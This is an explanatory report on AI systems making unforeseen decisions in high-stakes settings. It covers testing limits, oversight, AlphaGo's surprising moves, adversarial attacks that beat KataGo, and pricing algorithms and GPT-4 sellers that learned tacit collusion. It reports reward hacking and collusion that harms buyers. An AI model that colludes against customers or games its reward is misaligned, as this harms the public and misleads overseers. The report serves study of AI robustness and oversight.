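# Out-of-distribution decisions by AI systems in high-stakes settings

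## What it means for an AI decision to fall outside what was planned for

Out-of-distribution decisions are choices that an AI system makes in circumstances unlike those of its training and testing. A related problem arises when a system does something in ordinary circumstances that none of its designers foresaw. Both matter most in high-stakes settings such as medicine, road traffic, missile warning and computer security, where one wrong decision can kill people. Developers and regulators usually rely on human oversight to catch errors in these settings. But oversight tends to be weakest in unfamiliar or unforeseen cases, because the overseers' experience, rules and alarms also come from past cases, often the same ones used to train and test the system.

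### Training, reward and the limits of the data

Most modern AI systems get their behaviour from training, not from rules written by a programmer. In the simplest form, engineers feed the system many examples, measure how far each output is from the right answer, and adjust the system's internal numbers to shrink the gap. Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of right answers. The system observes a state (such as a board position or the road ahead), takes an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many rounds, training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The designers choose what to reward but not which actions the system takes, so it can reach a high score in a way that nobody anticipated.

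An AI agent is a language model (a program that has learned to produce text) that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as code, files and websites. Its trajectory is the full sequence of steps it takes on a task. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) stress in *Regulating AI Agents* that such systems plan and adapt over long stretches with only limited or intermittent supervision. A person may well see how a trajectory ended without seeing any of the steps.

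The training distribution is the range of situations a system learned from, together with how often each occurred. The frequencies matter as much as the range, because a car trained on millions of clear afternoons and three floods will have learned almost nothing about floods. A situation is out of distribution when it is so unlike those the system was trained and tested on that its performance in them is a poor guide to how it will behave. This is a matter of degree, with no exact boundary. Distribution shift is a change between the data a system learned from and the data it now receives. It can happen suddenly, as when a hospital replaces a scanner, or over years, as when a language picks up new slang.

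Older branches of engineering deal with this by limiting the conditions in which a system may operate. In *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, Dietterich (2025) describes the usual process. Engineers define the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a system is approved to operate, such as road types, weather and hours. They break it into scenarios, identify the hazards in each, estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm, settle on a risk that society will accept, and then design and test to that level. Autopilots, for example, come with specified altitudes, speeds and weather conditions, as Manheim and Homewood note in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025).

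Machine learning practitioners pool data from as many sources as they can, often data collected for another purpose, so, as Dietterich points out, nothing guarantees that the data cover the operational design domain well. This domain is the set of conditions in which a system is permitted to operate, whereas the training distribution describes the data it learned from. A mattress on an approved road at an approved hour is therefore inside the domain but may be outside the training distribution. Dietterich finds a defined domain only in narrow applications, so general-purpose AI mostly lacks one.

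### Novel situations and novel actions

A novel situation is a set of circumstances that a system encounters outside its training distribution. For example, a supermarket might order bread using software trained on years of ordinary sales. A burst water main then closes the only road to the shop, and sales drop to almost nothing. The software treats the slump as a fall in demand and cuts the next order, just as the road reopens and customers return for bread.

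A novel action is an option that the system finds and takes although its designers did not anticipate it, and it can come up in a thoroughly familiar situation. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. The job involved stock, prices and customers who liked a discount. Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. (A change of customers may have played a part there, so the line between the two kinds of novelty is not always clean.)

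The distinction matters for anyone who builds a safeguard. An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar an input is and raises an alarm above some threshold. It might have flagged the supermarket's empty week, though Dietterich notes that no method can guarantee to detect all novelty. It would have had little to flag in an office worker asking for a cheaper drink. Deferral, in which a system hands a decision to a person or a safer fallback, has a similar limit. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that asking can work under certain assumptions, but deferral helps only if something prompts the system to ask. To catch a novel action, somebody has to monitor the system's actions as well as its inputs.

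### Why a good record does not carry over

If a system passes 10,000 independent test cases without a failure, the usual 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is about 0.03%. For a true failure rate of *p*, the chance of passing *n* cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is about 3/*n*.

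Doctors have used this rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented it for samples above 30 to surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any report of zero events how thoroughly anyone looked for harm, and how many patients they followed and for how long. Both questions apply to AI tests with little change.

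Even if the bound holds, it can be too weak for high-stakes settings. A failure rate of 0.03% allows 300 failures in a million uses. Dietterich cites one death in 100 million hours as an acceptable risk in traditional safety engineering. To support that figure with operating records alone, a developer would need about 300 million hours without a death, or about 34,000 years of continuous operation for a single vehicle.

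Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that clean tests are useful evidence, but much weaker evidence about rare harms. If a model produces a harm in one of every 100 responses, 299 clean prompts are enough to keep the chance of wrongly certifying it below 5%. Kaur also considers using 520 prompts to distinguish a harm rate of one in 1,000 from a rate half as high. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would still assign about a 44% probability to the higher one after seeing no harmful responses.

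All these figures hold only if future cases come from the same distribution as the tests. Ten thousand drives without a failure in dry weather bound the failure rate in dry weather but not in snow. Dietterich points out that learning theory has the same restriction. If a system mostly handles cases that were rare in its training data, its error can be arbitrarily large.

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give a procedure for bounding the probability that the next run will show a type of failure not yet seen in testing. A developer can check the bound after every test and stop once it is low enough, without invalidating the guarantee. On a pool of about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, the procedure needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that this probability was below 10%. That number depends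 on how finely failures are sorted into types, and an AI model did the labelling, so the result is better read as an illustration than as a measure of any product's risk.

The guarantee requires test cases drawn independently from the conditions of actual use. Li and colleagues can relax this requirement if the tests differ from real use in an exactly known way, because the tester can then reweight the cases to correct for the difference. Reweighting can't correct for a novel situation, because nobody has measured how it differs from the tests. Li and colleagues call the problem hopeless if the failure rate can change arbitrarily from one moment to the next, since past draws then carry no information about future ones. They also concede that no amount of sampling can bound the expected harm from failures if an almost impossible event could do unlimited damage.

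OpenAI has some data on how much the gap between testing and use matters in practice. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model and had a newer one write the next reply. Among misbehaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. For disallowed content, such as sexual material, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test made of prompts that earlier models had handled badly. But for one kind of reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task), they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 and then counted 35.2 in real use, about 21 times as many. Most of the error appears to have come from differences between the test environment and the live product, and little from a change in what users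 asked of it.

### The four tasks of oversight

If testing cannot settle the matter beforehand, the system needs oversight while it runs. Oversight here means people or software noticing what a system does, understanding it, and correcting it in time. Manheim and Homewood use the word more narrowly and treat real-time control separately. Their analysis can be summarized as four requirements: the overseer must notice the failure, understand it, decide in time, and be able to correct it.

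Manheim and Homewood consider the ability to detect failures essential to all oversight. They add that a second reviewer helps if the first was careless, but not if both lack the understanding needed to recognise this type of failure.

Understanding a system means knowing its inputs and outputs, its parts, and how it responds to different kinds of change. When a language model alters code in a large system, the maintainers often do not know what the alteration will do, and Manheim and Homewood doubt that watching it happen in real time is meaningful. Harm may also occur before a person can grasp the problem and react, and AI agents can work at superhuman speed, several at once. A bank can often correct a fraudulent payment by reversing it, but many other harms cannot be corrected this way.

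Where nothing better exists, Manheim and Homewood suggest a crude measure that multiplies the share of risks covered by the share of failures detected and the share remedied. If each is 90%, the product is 73%. If detection is close to zero, the product is too, even when the other two shares are high.

Unfamiliar cases do harm mainly by being hard to detect, because overseers' experience and procedures both come from failures that have already happened. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose safety plan assumes that a passenger could take over in heavy rain, until the operator starts using it to carry children. Another car pulls over and waits for instructions, which works until it is delivering parcels with nobody inside to notice. In both examples the car may be doing exactly what its designers intended, but the assumption behind the oversight no longer holds.

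Alarms also cover only what someone planned for. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that somebody must specify in advance the triggers that make a kill-switch shut a system down. Dietterich gives a smaller example, a car that must stay two metres from pedestrians. If a pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way, the car records a distance of more than two metres and no problem. The alarm has no rule for this kind of near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

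Human oversight can still work in a novel situation, because people can reason about things they have never encountered, and an overseer usually has wider experience of the world than the system does. But a long record with almost no errors makes oversight harder, because it gives overseers very little practice. Manheim and Homewood list boredom, alert fatigue and fading skill among the ways human control breaks down.

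### What makes a domain dangerous

An odd decision by a vending machine costs some money. Four properties make a domain dangerous: errors cannot be undone, time is short, many copies of a system act alike, and there are few past examples. This report uses the same properties to compare the cases that follow, from Go programs to robotaxis, nuclear warning and AI agents under test.

An irreversible error is a mistake whose harm no later decision can undo. Plaut and colleagues observe that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards, yet nearly all of learning theory assumes that a system can try everything and recover. They illustrate the difficulty with two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without outside knowledge, an agent can learn which is which only by trying one, which commits it permanently to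 the result.

An overseer who has only a few minutes to understand an unfamiliar situation can't call in a specialist, collect more data or wait, as they could with a week. They fall back on the existing procedure, which was written for a different case.

Many copies of one system can all fail at once when they meet the same condition, which is called a correlated failure. If a thousand cars run identical software, a baffling road sign may lead them all to make the same mistake, whereas human drivers would make different mistakes and many would make none. A plan for rescuing one stranded car would then be no use. Testing many copies also provides less evidence than their number suggests, since a thousand copies in the same fog are closer to one trial than to a thousand. Li and colleagues leave swarms of interacting agents to future work because such agents do not act independently.

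When there are few past examples, neither the system nor its overseers have much to learn from, and the failure rate is hard to estimate. After ten cases without a failure, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 26%, and even that assumes the eleventh case will resemble the first ten.

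## Go programs whose surprising moves experts could not judge

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Each tries to surround more territory, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. Everyone can see every move, the rules never change and each game has a winner, so an overseer can easily notice a strange move, but understanding it is harder. In 2016 professional players watched a program make a series of strange moves and often could not tell which were brilliant and which were blunders.

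### How AlphaGo chose its moves

AlphaGo, built by the AI company DeepMind, combined two neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting many internal numbers) with a search through possible continuations. According to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, a policy network reduced the number of moves to consider, and a value network estimated the probability of winning from a position. The policy network first learned from about 30 million moves in games between strong human players to estimate how likely such a player was to choose each legal move. DeepMind then improved the system with reinforcement learning by having it play against versions of itself.

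AlphaGo combined the two networks in a search. Starting from the current position, it followed a promising move, then a promising reply, and so on until it reached a position it had not yet examined. It estimated the chance of winning from there and used that estimate to update the value of every move along the path. It repeated this many thousands of times.

To decide which move to follow, AlphaGo took the average value the search had found so far for each candidate and added a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*). Here *P* is the policy network's probability for the move, and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it. A move that few humans would play had a tiny bonus, so the search tried it often only if the positions after it kept scoring well.

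AlphaGo chose moves to maximize its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. Some of its moves therefore looked slack to professionals even when it was well ahead.

### Move 37 and move 78

AlphaGo won the first of its five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, in Seoul in March 2016. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Google reported after the match that AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing there at one in 10,000.

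The commentators could not assess the move. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, called it creative and unique. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo the previous October and then advised its developers, was also puzzled. After about ten seconds, he saw how the stone worked with the others AlphaGo had played. Google Arts & Culture quotes him saying that the move goes against all conventional teaching and that no experienced human would have played it. Lee took unusually long to reply, and AlphaGo won the game after 211 moves.

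The move's contribution to the win is less certain than its fame suggests. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the company's history of the project, credits it with helping to win the game. But An Younggil, another professional, thought that Lee answered it superbly and that the lead changed hands several times before the endgame. The win is weak evidence of the move's quality, since AlphaGo made about a hundred moves, but it does show that the move was not the disaster a cautious overseer might have feared.

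AlphaGo also won game three, and by the middle of game four commentators were again starting to dismiss Lee's chances. At move 78, he wedged a white stone into the centre of the board, a move to which AlphaGo had also given a one in 10,000 chance. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's running report on the match, Hassabis (2016) noted that AlphaGo responded with a mistake at move 79. According to his tweets reprinted in *Human outsmarts AI*, the value network's output was still around 70% at that point and fell sharply only at move 87. AlphaGo then played a run of very bad moves and resigned after move 180.

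In the fourth game, AlphaGo was making real mistakes. According to *Alphago deepmind go match 4 result*, a news report on the game, commentators again wondered whether its baffling moves were mistakes or unusual strategies that would eventually work. Moves that looked like errors earlier in the match had turned out to be sound, so the experts had learned to give the program the benefit of the doubt. After game two, An had even suggested reading a slack-looking move by AlphaGo as a "declaration of victory".

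David Ormerod, who analysed the match for the website Go Game Guru, suspected that AlphaGo lost because its search had discarded the crucial line of play as too unlikely to examine. That would fit the low probability AlphaGo gave to move 78, but an AlphaGo researcher interviewed in the University of Toronto's *Behind scenes Google DeepMind challenge match AlphaGo versus Lee Se-dol* cautioned that it was difficult to say exactly which weakness had caused the loss.

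DeepMind announced a fix within months, but it had needed Lee to expose the problem. NPR's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reported that DeepMind's programmers admitted they were not good enough at Go to test AlphaGo's weaknesses themselves. beSUCCESS, a technology news site, quotes the team as saying that weaknesses were hard to find through internal evaluations alone.

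### A weak player that beat a superhuman program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) automated the search for such weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by playing against itself. One might expect self-play to remove weaknesses, since training pushes the program to counter any trick that beats it. In an idealised form, self-play provably leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

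Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's weights. It began by playing randomly and would have lost every game against the full program, so they started it against older, weaker versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones whenever it won often enough. Later they also let KataGo search more.

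Wang and colleagues' first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. When they added a rule that blocked premature passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 of its test games. They then repeated the whole training process against the patched program, which produced an attacker that exploited a different weakness.

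The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, usually around a small group of the attacker's own, and then captures the ring. An attentive amateur would see the danger and save the stones. KataGo's value network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

The usual measure of KataGo's search is "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits, yet it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games at that setting. It still lost 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

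The attacker is a bad Go player that amateurs beat easily, but it beats KataGo, which beats those amateurs. Go players can normally be ranked by strength, but these results form a loop. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

People could learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used ring attacks against several other leading programs. Many people had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

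### Defences that held only against known attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions. The original attacker soon won none of its 50 games against a newer version. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two alternatives. In the first alternative, an attacker looked for a new exploit and KataGo then trained against it, for nine rounds. In the second, they trained a strong Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. They tried this because KataGo's developer had suggested that the program's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board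 from small neighbourhoods, used a local rule to assess whether a group was safe, and that this rule broke down for large groups.

| Defence tested by Tseng and colleagues | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, version of December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Practice from ring positions, version of May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
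| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, attacker from the final round | 42% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% | 65,536 |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it needs to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its input included a list of the moves the rule forbids.

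The defences helped somewhat. Against the program with nine rounds of training, the separately trained attacker's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. The attacker from the final round did better under deep search, but its training took 26% of the computing power spent on the defender. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources. But small changes in the shape or size of a ring, which hardly matter to a human, can be enough to defeat the program again.

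They suggest that a large and varied enough collection of attacks might eventually close the gap. Finding attacks was the bottleneck, taking 18 times as much computing power as training the defence. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents a method called MADRID that looks for a program's weak spots without training a new attacker, which could reduce the computing power needed. It still uses the 97% win rate as its example from Go, but that figure is for a 2022 network and doesn't show how KataGo would fare today.

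### Why search favours options whose value it overestimates

An opponent who looks for a program's errors will find some, but a program can also run into its own errors simply by choosing the option with the highest estimated value. High estimates come partly from good options and partly from overestimation, so the chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that this happens even when each estimate is right on average. If three options are all worth 0 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the three estimates will average 0.85.

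Unfamiliar options make this much worse. Suppose a program compares 100 options that are all truly worth 0. Its estimates have normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 1 for the 90 familiar options and 5 for the ten unfamiliar ones. The highest estimate averages about 2.5 among the familiar options and about 7.7 among the unfamiliar ones. An unfamiliar option has the highest estimate overall about 97% of the time, although only one option in ten is unfamiliar and all are worth the same.

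The standard remedy is to discount each estimate according to how unreliable it is. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler do this with hierarchical Bayesian analysis. If the program assumes beforehand that true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, it should multiply each estimate by 1/(1 + *s*²), where *s* is the standard deviation of that estimate’s error. The best familiar estimate is then halved, to about 1.2, while the best unfamiliar one is divided by 26, to 0.3, which makes it the lower of the two.

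This works only if the program can identify which estimates are unreliable. If it treats all 100 as equally good, it halves the 7.7 as well, and an unfamiliar option still has the highest estimate, at almost 4. KataGo had much the same problem with the rings. Its value network gave near-certain evaluations in the positions where it was most wrong, so a discount based on its own confidence would not have helped.

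Go programs are slightly less exposed than this example, because search also corrects errors. It plays a line forward and may reveal a bad move a few moves later. The attacker's win rate against KataGo fell from 97.3% at 4,096 visits to 82% at a million and 72% at 10 million. Searching further ahead helps much less if the program also misjudges the positions it reaches.

AlphaGo's policy network assigned low probabilities to moves that no human would play, so the search chose such a move only if it evaluated the move highly. It chose move 37 this way. But the search also used the network's probabilities for the opponent's replies, which may be why AlphaGo was unprepared for move 78. If designers reduce the network's influence, the program plays more original moves but also more moves that it overestimates. Increasing that influence may leave the program less prepared for an opponent who plays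 original moves.

### What an overseer could have done

A rule that blocked any move with a human probability of one in 10,000 would have stopped move 37. Trusting the program whenever it surprised people would have allowed its blunders in game four. No threshold on surprise alone could have avoided both errors, because AlphaGo gave the same probability to its own celebrated move 37 and to move 78, which beat it. The low probability of move 78 was still a useful warning that the game had reached unfamiliar ground, but it didn't indicate what to do next.

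The programs' estimates of their own chances of winning also gave little warning, because they fell when little could still be corrected. AlphaGo's estimate fell eight moves after its mistake, and KataGo's often fell one move before it lost the ring.

Checking one program's moves with a second program helps only if the two have different weaknesses. Without retraining, the attacker built for KataGo won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but people have since beaten both programs with ring attacks. The vision transformer had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that plays only copies of itself may never explore such positions. If they are right, several programs trained by self-play could all rate the same disastrous move as good.

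A human player of modest skill would be a better check on ring attacks than a second superhuman program, since novices can learn to defend against them. The same player would probably have vetoed move 37. An overseer weaker than the system can therefore help with errors that people easily recognise, but will also reject some good moves that people don't understand. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Letting move 37 go ahead risked at most the loss of one exhibition game. If a wrong move could kill someone, a veto would be worth having even if it occasionally blocked a brilliant move.

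### How far a game supports claims about the world

Tseng and colleagues argue that it should be unusually easy to make a system robust in Go, because the programs are far better than people, an opponent can only make legal moves or pass, and the designers already knew which attack to defend against. If robustness is this hard to achieve in Go, they expect it to be harder in open-ended settings. The argument has some force against the assumption that greater ability will remove strange failures by itself, since KataGo was already superhuman and still had them.

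The Go experiments cannot show how often such failures will occur when nobody is looking for them. Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Their attacker could also query KataGo without limit and used over 2,000 days of processor time to search for a flaw, whereas a self-driving car meets a flooded road by chance. Years of ordinary play had apparently not revealed the ring weakness.

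Go has only some of the properties that make a domain dangerous. A player cannot take back a move and has limited time to choose one, and identical copies of KataGo fail in the same ways. But players can always start another game, and a developer can generate millions of practice games at no risk to anyone, which few high-stakes domains allow.

Go's clear result also matters, because the program is rewarded for winning, which is exactly what its designers want. In other settings, the reward can differ from what the designers want, as when pricing algorithms learn to collude or AI agents raise a test score by unplanned means. A high score may then be accurate even though the action is wrong. Game four ended with a resignation, so everyone knew within hours that something had gone wrong. A doctor who overrules a strange recommendation may never learn whether it was a good one, like move 37.

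## Pricing and trading algorithms that learned to collude

A shop's pricing algorithm is rewarded for making a profit, which suits the shop but not always its customers. In simulations, economists have found that such algorithms can learn to keep prices high together without being told to and without exchanging messages. The market can be ordinary, so the action is novel rather than the situation. Overseers also find this hard to notice, because the firm that runs the algorithm sees only good results.

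### Two sellers that learned by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms selling similar products that each cost 1 to make. In every round, both firms simultaneously chose a price from a list of 15. A formula then determined how much each firm sold. The cheaper product sold more, but some customers still bought the more expensive one, and some bought neither if both were expensive.

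The competitive price in this market is about 1.47. At that price, neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its own price alone. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. The 15 prices run from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price.

A Q-learning algorithm sets each firm's price. Q-learning is a simple kind of reinforcement learning that works by filling in a table. The algorithm remembers only the two prices from the previous round, so it can find itself in 15 × 15 = 225 situations. For each of them the table holds one number per available price, or 3,375 numbers in all. Each number, called *Q*, estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After every round the algorithm corrects one entry:

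new *Q* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q* + *α* × (profit this round + *δ* × highest *Q* in the next situation)

The learning rate *α* sets how much a single result changes the estimate. The discount factor *δ* is 0.95, so profit in the next round counts for 95% as much as profit now. A price can therefore have a high *Q* because of the profits that tend to follow it, even if another price would earn more immediately.

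The algorithms start by choosing prices at random because they can only learn how profitable a price is by trying it. After *t* rounds, they choose at random with probability *e*^(−*βt*), where *β* sets how quickly the experimenting declines, and otherwise choose the price with the highest *Q*. Calvano's team ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and counted a session as finished once neither algorithm's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds. The algorithms had no prior knowledge of the market, no way to communicate except through their prices and no instruction to cooperate.

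To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues used the profit gain:

profit gain = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0 if the firms earn what they would under competition and 1 if they earn as much as a monopolist would. In this market, each firm earns about 0.22 per round at the competitive price and about 0.34 at the monopoly price. If the algorithms averaged 0.32, the profit gain would be (0.32 − 0.22) / (0.34 − 0.22), or about 0.83.

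Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation, the average profit gain ranged from 70% to 90%. It was 85% in the setting the team studied most closely, but fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. It dropped below 60% when a competitor entered and left the market at random.

### Why neither seller undercut the other

High prices alone do not prove collusion. Two badly trained algorithms might charge too much because they never learned that a lower price would be more profitable. Economists usually reserve the term "collusion" for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments that make each seller better off keeping its price high.

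To find out which they had, Calvano and colleagues waited until the algorithms had settled and then forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. After that, both went back to following their tables. The other algorithm responded by cutting its own price. Where both had settled at 1.78, it cut by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whether the forced cut had been large or small. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the first algorithm's discounted profits by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

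After a small forced price cut, both algorithms lowered their prices further in the next round before raising them again. The further cut suggests a short price war rather than a simple drift back to a stable level.

Two further checks support this reading. An algorithm with no memory of past prices cannot punish a rival, and without memory the profit gain was small. An algorithm that ignores future profit loses nothing by being punished, and when the team reduced *δ*, the weight on future profit, to 0.35, the gain fell to 16%. The coarse list of prices alone could explain about 12 points of that. The gain rose slightly again at still lower values of *δ*, which the team attributed to a side effect on the speed of learning. So the same kind of algorithm priced more or less competitively when punishment could not work.

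### Poor learning and slow learning

The main technical objection is that the high prices are a product of training, because an algorithm that stops experimenting too early may settle on a high price by mistake. Calvano and colleagues found that the profit gain tended to be largest when the algorithms experimented a lot and forgot slowly, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right. In their main setting, both algorithms were making the best possible reply to each other in about half the sessions. Across all sessions, the algorithms earned on average only 0.2% less profit than they would have with the best reply.

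The objection is stronger in financial markets. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated traders who know more than the rest of the market about an asset's value. If such a trader buys heavily, the price rises and reveals what the trader knows, so trading cautiously is more profitable. But each trader has an incentive to trade a little more than the others, and this competition reduces profits. Traders run by reinforcement learning all limited their trading and kept profits above the competitive level "without agreement, communication, or intent".

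In an earlier abstract, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023) identify two separate causes of the extra profit. One is the threat of punishment, as with the sellers. The other is biased learning, so some of the extra profit does come from algorithms that learned the wrong lesson.

Calvano's team expected firms to drop algorithms that optimise badly, which would make such mistakes a minor concern for regulators. That is probably right for mistakes that lose money. But if two rival algorithms both err towards high prices, both owners earn more than they would under competition and have little reason to look for a fault, while buyers pay as much as they would if the algorithms had learned to collude at those prices.

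Speed is a more serious problem for the original experiment. In a typical setting, the algorithms needed 850,000 rounds to settle, or about eight years if each round lasted five minutes. Calvano and colleagues replied that profits began to rise long before the algorithms settled, and that in financial markets millions of rounds could pass within days or even hours.

Firms could also train their algorithms in a simulation first, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo. But much of what the algorithms learned applied only to the partner they had trained with. When the team paired trained algorithms with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

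### Language models that needed no training period

A language model is already trained on a large amount of text, so a firm can use it to set prices immediately. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested two copies of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, in nearly the same market as Calvano's team used, but for only 300 rounds. Each copy set the price for one firm. In every round, it received its costs, up to 100 rounds of past prices and results, and its own notes from the previous round. The researchers instructed each copy to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or retaliation or revealing that the competitor was also a computer program.

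The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. In one, they repeated that the model should avoid actions that undermine profitability. In the other, they encouraged it to consider risky or aggressive options and noted that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but markedly higher with the first, where total profits were close to a monopolist's. Prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly level, so these sellers were not optimising perfectly either.

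Models with the first set of instructions also answered, when asked, that a lower price sells more, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the difference. A manager could easily write either version without thinking of collusion, and a regulator would find nothing to object to in either.

Fish and colleagues then looked for a reason in the models' notes. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers returned to an early round of the runs, replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it set a price again. The prices were substantially higher than without the change. This is good evidence that writing about avoiding a price war can raise prices, but weaker evidence about how much of the overall effect it explains,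 since fewer than three sentences in a thousand mentioned price wars.

The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than GPT-4. They also held with random noise, differences in demand between the firms, and competitors that used different algorithms. The behaviour extends beyond prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model firms with a memory divided up a market by concentrating on different products, without communicating directly.

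Some companies have begun to use generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues name Delta Air Lines, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for second-hand goods. This makes the experiments more relevant, but it is not evidence that any of these companies' tools collude.

### Margins at German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) did not know which stations had bought the software, so in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices.

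Margins rose at stations that adopted the software, but only at those with local competitors. Harrington (2024) quotes the main finding that where two or three stations shared a market, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. In a working-paper version, Assad and her coauthors put the average increase at 9% for stations with competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, they found no change when one adopted the software and a 28% increase when both did.

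Stations choose whether to adopt the software, and those that do may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their margins. The working paper addressed this by using decisions made at brand headquarters, which depend less on conditions at any single station. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, stations with no competitor should have gained too, but they did not.

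None of this shows what the software did. Harrington notes that many German stations used a program from one company, a2i Systems, so some neighbouring stations that both adopted pricing software may well have had the same supplier. The study is therefore strong evidence that competition weakened, but much weaker evidence that separate algorithms learned to punish each other's price cuts.

### Cartel law and the missing agreement

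In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, an opinion piece about the trading study, Brown (2025) asks how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. For the economics, this is mostly a dispute over the word "collusion", because the extra profits exist whatever the behavior is called. Brown has a point about the law, though. Calvano and colleagues note that antitrust policy typically targets only explicit agreements between competitors, and their algorithms left no trace of one.

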